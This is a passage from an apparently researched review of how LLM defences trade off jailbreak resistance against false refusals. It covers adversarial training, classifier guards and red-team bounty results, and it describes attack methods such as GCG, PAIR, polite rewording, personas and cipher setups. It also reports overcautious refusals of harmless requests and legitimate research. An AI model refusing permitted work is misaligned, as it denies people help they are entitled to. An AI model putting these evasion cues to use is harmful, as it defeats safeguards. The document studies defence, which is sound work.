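The opposite question is whether making a model harder to attack also reduces its false refusals. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) examined a model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that repeatedly searches for harmful suffixes. The model resisted every GCG attack in the test, but it refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions and answered only 17 of 40 plainly harmless requests, refusing even "Tell me a story".

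Xhonneux and colleagues found a likely reason in the training data, where most harmful requests were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused to tell a story on command but told one when asked "Could you please". The polite wording could also get it to answer a harmful request. One surface cue was therefore behind both errors, and it arose from training meant to make the model safer.

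But the cue affected false refusals much more than missed harm. Politely worded harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2, compared with 52.5% against a similar model without adversarial training. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the automatic classifier labelled some harmful answers as safe.

Standard evaluation had missed the false refusals. Developers usually test a model on exam questions without its chat template, and in that format the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly above the comparison model. The refusals appeared only when Xhonneux and colleagues used the template, as a real chat service would. A repair can therefore appear to preserve usefulness in standard tests while making the model refuse users' harmless requests.

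Xhonneux and colleagues' own method, CAT, attacks the numbers that represent each token, called embeddings, instead of searching for new text. It looks for a small change to the embeddings of a harmful request that makes a harmful answer more likely, then updates the model to reduce:

loss = −log P(refusal | altered harmful request) + log P(harmful answer | altered harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | ordinary request)

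The last term discourages the model from refusing everything. A variant, CAPO, drops the ordinary requests and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The table shows the results. Each attack rate is based on 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Exam questions refused (of 5,700) | GCG success | PAIR success |
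|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 100% | 0 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 99% | 217 | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-3 Mini, original | 97.5% | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 65% | 20 | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 90% | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B, original | 100% | 0 | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 100% | 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 100% | 0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |

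(For PAIR against R2D2, the paper gives 40% in its text and 60% in its table.)

None of the adversarially trained models made fewer false refusals than its original, but most of the originals had none to reduce on these easy tests. The increase in false refusals varied widely. Gemma with CAPO became much harder to attack without refusing any more harmless requests, which a stricter refusal threshold alone is unlikely to achieve. CAT made Phi-3 Mini refuse about a third of the harmless requests without making PAIR any less successful.

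The failures of R2D2 and of Phi-3 with CAT resemble those of the digit classifiers in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments. Those classifiers became stable within a radius by giving every nearby image the same label. Adversarial training likewise teaches a model to refuse everything near a harmful request, and some harmless requests may lie nearby. But the Gemma results show that adversarial training doesn't have to increase false refusals, at least on harmless requests as easy as these.

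Xhonneux and colleagues also trained models to prefer refusals without including attacks in the training. The models got better at refusing ordinary harmful requests but remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The success rate of the GCG attack fell by only 2.5 points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 points for Phi-3.

### Training without the usual refusal signal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) aimed their repair at a signal inside the model, which they called the refusal feature and calculated with the difference-of-means method. In three models, four kinds of attack moved the activations of harmful requests in roughly the opposite direction to this feature, making them more like those of harmless requests. Resetting the feature to its usual level for harmful requests stopped nearly all the attacks from working.

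The reset shows that the attacks depend on weakening this signal, but it doesn't show that the models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers reset the feature only on known attacks. Setting it to the same level on harmless requests would presumably make the models refuse those too, since adding a refusal direction has that effect.

Yu and colleagues' training method removes the refusal feature from harmful requests while teaching the model to refuse them, so the model has to find other evidence of harm. Like the word repair, this stops the most convenient signal from deciding the outcome. But unlike the words, the refusal feature may represent real harm as well as surface cues, and a model trained without it could learn to rely on worse evidence. Yu and colleagues report that the method made all three models harder to attack while preserving abilities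 such as question answering. The R2D2 model also kept its exam score, so preserved ability is weak evidence about false refusals.

### Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal

*HARC* bases its repair on the idea that a model may represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to play a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR's rewritten prompts did the reverse, and disguising a request as code weakened both signals. Attacks that produce harmful answers can therefore interfere with different parts of the process, which makes a single internal cause of adversarial vulnerability less likely.

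These results only partly agree with those of Yu and colleagues, who found that all their attacks weakened one signal. They measured that signal at the end of the user's turn, where *HARC* measures harmfulness, so both papers may be describing the same effect of PAIR. The results still differ for handwritten jailbreaks, which weakened the signal in Yu and colleagues' experiments, whereas the persona attack in *HARC* left the harmfulness signal in place.

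*HARC* also reports that the harmfulness signal often returned while the model was writing its harmful answer, by which time it rarely changed course. The training method therefore acts on both the prompt and the response. For a harmful request, it measures how closely the activations align with the harmfulness direction (h) and with the refusal direction (r), and penalises the model if either falls below a margin m:

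loss on a harmful request = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

loss on a harmless request = max(0, h) + max(0, r)

Suppose m is 0.5. If the model recognises a harmful request but would still answer it, with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. If the model would refuse a harmless request, with h = −0.1 and r = 0.3, the loss is 0.3, again from the refusal signal. Training raises the refusal signal in the first case and lowers it in the second, so it can reduce both errors without changing how well the model recognises harm. Other terms in the loss teach explicit refusals and keep responses to harmless requests close to the original model's.

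According to *HARC*, this training cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and both models refused fewer harmless requests than before. Moving the refusal threshold alone can't reduce both errors, so if these results hold, the models must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least for some requests. The improvement could be uneven, for example if the models became stricter with text that looks like a jailbreak and more lenient with everything else.

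The loss doesn't test in isolation whether a faulty link caused both errors, although the method's name, short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling", suggests that one did. Its harmfulness terms also train the model to recognise harm it had missed, and its terms for harmless requests train the model directly against false refusals. Both errors could therefore fall because of a stronger link, better recognition or two separate corrections. To isolate the link, researchers would have to train only the refusal signal, and only on requests that the model already recognises as harmful, then check whether the model also stops refusing harmless ones.

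## Deployed systems: what developers and outside testers report

Researchers who train their own small models can change one thing at a time, but companies that run a public service combine several safeguards, and outsiders usually see only the combined result. Reports on deployed systems are therefore better evidence of whether both errors can be reduced at the same time than of what causes them.

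### An early test of one deployed classifier

In 2017 Google and its partner Jigsaw launched Perspective, a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is, from 0% to 100%. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) edited nine insulting sentences from Perspective's website. Small changes to the spelling of the insults cut the average score from 85% to 14%. Adding "not" instead, as in "you're not an idiot", lowered it only to 76%.

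The misspellings produced sensitivity errors and the negations produced invariance errors. A classifier that reacts to the familiar spelling of an insult and mostly ignores the words around it would make both. One surface cue therefore seems to have caused both the evasion and the false alarms, though nine hand-picked sentences can't give an error rate. Hosseini and colleagues also warned that a spelling checker, which would catch many of the altered insults, might cause more false alarms.

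This test is now old, and later assessments of Perspective disagree. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces some false alarms to the training data, where most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were labelled "toxic". The labels were mostly right, but the classifier learned to associate the identity words with toxicity. The paper reports that Perspective had improved greatly by 2020. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found troubling gaps after a 2022 update, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which concentrates on negated insults, reports no significant improvement since 2017. The assessments may disagree because they looked at different errors. For example, rebalancing the training comments that mention religion doesn't teach a classifier how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

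### Screening requests and responses

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to guard its Claude chatbots. One checks the user's request. The other checks the response as Claude writes it, estimates after each token how likely the full response is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a threshold. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model turns this list into example conversations. The developers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of attack, then train the classifiers on the results.

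Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, no submitted attack got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public service.

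Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the testers' prompts to see what each safeguard contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% after safety training. It fell to 2% with the request classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. On these prompts, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers and very little from Claude's own refusals. (The rates were low even without safeguards, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers.)

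The team then improved the method, mainly by adding examples of harmless topics, training on more data and resetting the thresholds. When they applied it to the prototype's forbidden topics, the new classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic, down from 44%, and let through even fewer of the testers' attacks. A looser threshold alone can't explain this, because on the bell-curve assumptions used for d′, loosening it enough to cut refusals that far would have raised attack success from 0.5% to about 8%. However, the testers had designed their attacks for the prototype, so the new classifiers had an easier test.

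The paper's main figures come from a third set of classifiers that covers only chemical weapons. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

Adding synthetic examples of harmless topics to the classifiers' training data improved their robustness to attacks by over 40%. This is likely because the developers set each threshold to keep false refusals below a limit. A classifier that mistakes fewer harmless requests for harmful ones can use a stricter threshold within the same limit, so it catches more attacks. In a system tuned this way, any improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce missed harm, so false refusals and missed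 harm can improve together even if they don't come from the same shortcut.

In one part of the design, the developers deliberately relied on a surface cue. They trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code or cipher, whatever the hidden message is. This closes off a class of attacks, but the classifier can't distinguish them from a user's attempt to play a harmless cipher game with Claude.

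### What the change between versions shows

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further attacks on this design, including some in which neither the request nor the response looked harmful alone. They first added an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the request. To reduce compute, they then had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on Claude's activations, which adds almost no compute because Claude produces those activations anyway.

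In the table, a serious vulnerability is a method that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities / attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
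| Two stages | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Each of the three newer systems had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than the previous design and also refused less traffic, so attack resistance and false refusals don't trade off at a fixed rate. Within any one system, changing the threshold still reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a better classifier can reduce both.

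Refusals fell less than the abstract suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but when they reran the previous design, its rate was only 0.073%. They had also tuned the main classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of a public set of conversations, so any improvement in telling harmful content from harmless content would mostly appear as greater robustness rather than fewer refusals.

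The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the number of queries suggests. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities where the old rate predicts about 19, but the guarded models and some of the bounty terms also differed. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but outside experts later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

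The exchange classifier is the most interesting case for the common-cause claim because one change roughly halved both errors. A classifier that sees only half of an exchange lacks information it needs both to recognise a disguised answer and to clear an innocent one that looks odd alone. But the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the previous response classifier, and greater ability could have reduced both errors without the extra context.

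The probe and the separate classifier were trained on much the same data, but their scores on attacks agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. Combining them therefore helps, because one can catch what the other misses. The lower agreement also suggests that their mistakes don't all come from one defect in the training data.

Developers can learn little about missed harm from figures on real traffic, because so few real requests are harmful. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a guard blocks 95% of those and 0.05% of the rest. In a million exchanges, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. If it caught only half of the harmful ones, the share of all exchanges it blocked would fall only from 0.060% to 0.055%. Developers therefore have to measure missed harm on attacks they collect themselves, and the result depends on which attacks they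 choose.

### Training that judges the answer

Classifiers like these still make a yes-or-no decision. In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach it had used to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts with a failure of refusal training in o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings, o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. This is brittleness, and at least one of the two decisions must have been wrong.

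Safe-completion training scores the response instead of the decision to refuse. One judge gives a helpfulness score h and another a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a request could come from a student or from someone planning harm. A fully detailed answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for 0.6, so training favours it. The method suits requests that don't reveal the user's intent, because the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still refuse anyone who states a plan to do harm.

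Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. On ambiguous ("dual-use") requests, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model, and GPT-5's responses were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. The safe-completion model's safe responses were also slightly more helpful than the refusal-trained model's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

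Both errors therefore became less common on these prompts. On openly malicious requests about crime and other illicit acts, however, the matched model was slightly less safe with this approach than with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably less severe. In a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

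The method makes missing information matter less but does not supply it. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the neutral version of the pyrotechnics question, it declined to give any of the numbers, referred to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A licensed fireworks technician who asked the same question would still not have the answer. The paper's helpfulness scale gives credit for suitable alternatives, so such a response could still score fairly high. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model resists a determined attacker.

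### Figures in the newest system cards

Developers now publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. The summaries usually mention both false refusals and attacks but seldom include figures for both. The table draws on OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI post on preparing that model for release, and the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The last row comes from Vrinda Goel's news report *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (2026), which covers a November release.

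| Model | False refusals | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol; no figure | Refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | "Rarely"; no figure | No critical-severity jailbreak found; no figure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1; no figure | Cyber and biology safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's; no figure |

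The 91.5% in OpenAI's post is hard to interpret without a matching false refusal rate. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1% of harmless security questions. If Astra differed only in having a stricter threshold, the rise from 59% to 91.5% would imply that it refused about 12% of them. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. If that is also true of security questions, Astra must be better at telling unsafe questions from harmless ones. But OpenAI chose the tests, and outsiders can't check the claim without the numbers.

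Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 99.78%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.13% to 0.23%. Converted to d′ and c, these figures suggest that Opus 4.5 has slightly better discrimination and a stricter threshold. The conversion is rough because such small error rates depend on very few responses. The tests also used plain requests rather than attacks.

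In Opus 5.5, the model became more permissive while the classifiers around it became more cautious. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. A higher refusal threshold would produce this pattern. For the classifiers, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false positives. A user whose request fails can't tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible, and a single refusal rate for the whole product would hide the difference.

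### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Wider margins mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its cyber classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. The 2025 classifiers had a similar problem with chemistry. They blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. That increase was about nine times the one in general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad academic test and 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes mostly to the classifiers' limited ability.

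A low average block rate can also hide users who are blocked in nearly every session. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes one such complaint, from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that in Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5's safeguards fired on the first turn of nearly every session, even when he had typed only "hello!" The outlet is little known and the report concerns one user. If it is accurate, the greeting itself is very unlikely to be the trigger, so the cause may be something else in the classifier's input, or a software fault. His report is consistent with Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions, because the blocks may be concentrated among a few users.

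That average can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the probe-based classifiers either, since a session may contain many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one block.

An attacker could also use false alarms to deny other people service, by planting text that their systems will read and their guards will flag.

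Some false refusals come from the rules about what to block rather than from a classifier's mistakes. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic began letting all users search source code for security weaknesses, but still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Defenders blocked by the old rule can now search source code, even if the classifier is no more accurate than before.

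Developers are also trying to learn more about who is asking. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards restrict that work less. When Fable refuses a researcher's request and Mythos answers it, the model's ability to understand the request is the same in both cases. Verification removes that false refusal without making Fable easier or harder to jailbreak, so at least some false refusals can be fixed without changing adversarial vulnerability.

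OpenAI, by contrast, trained Astra to refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets OpenAI keep a looser threshold for most users, but anyone it flags by mistake will face more false refusals than before.
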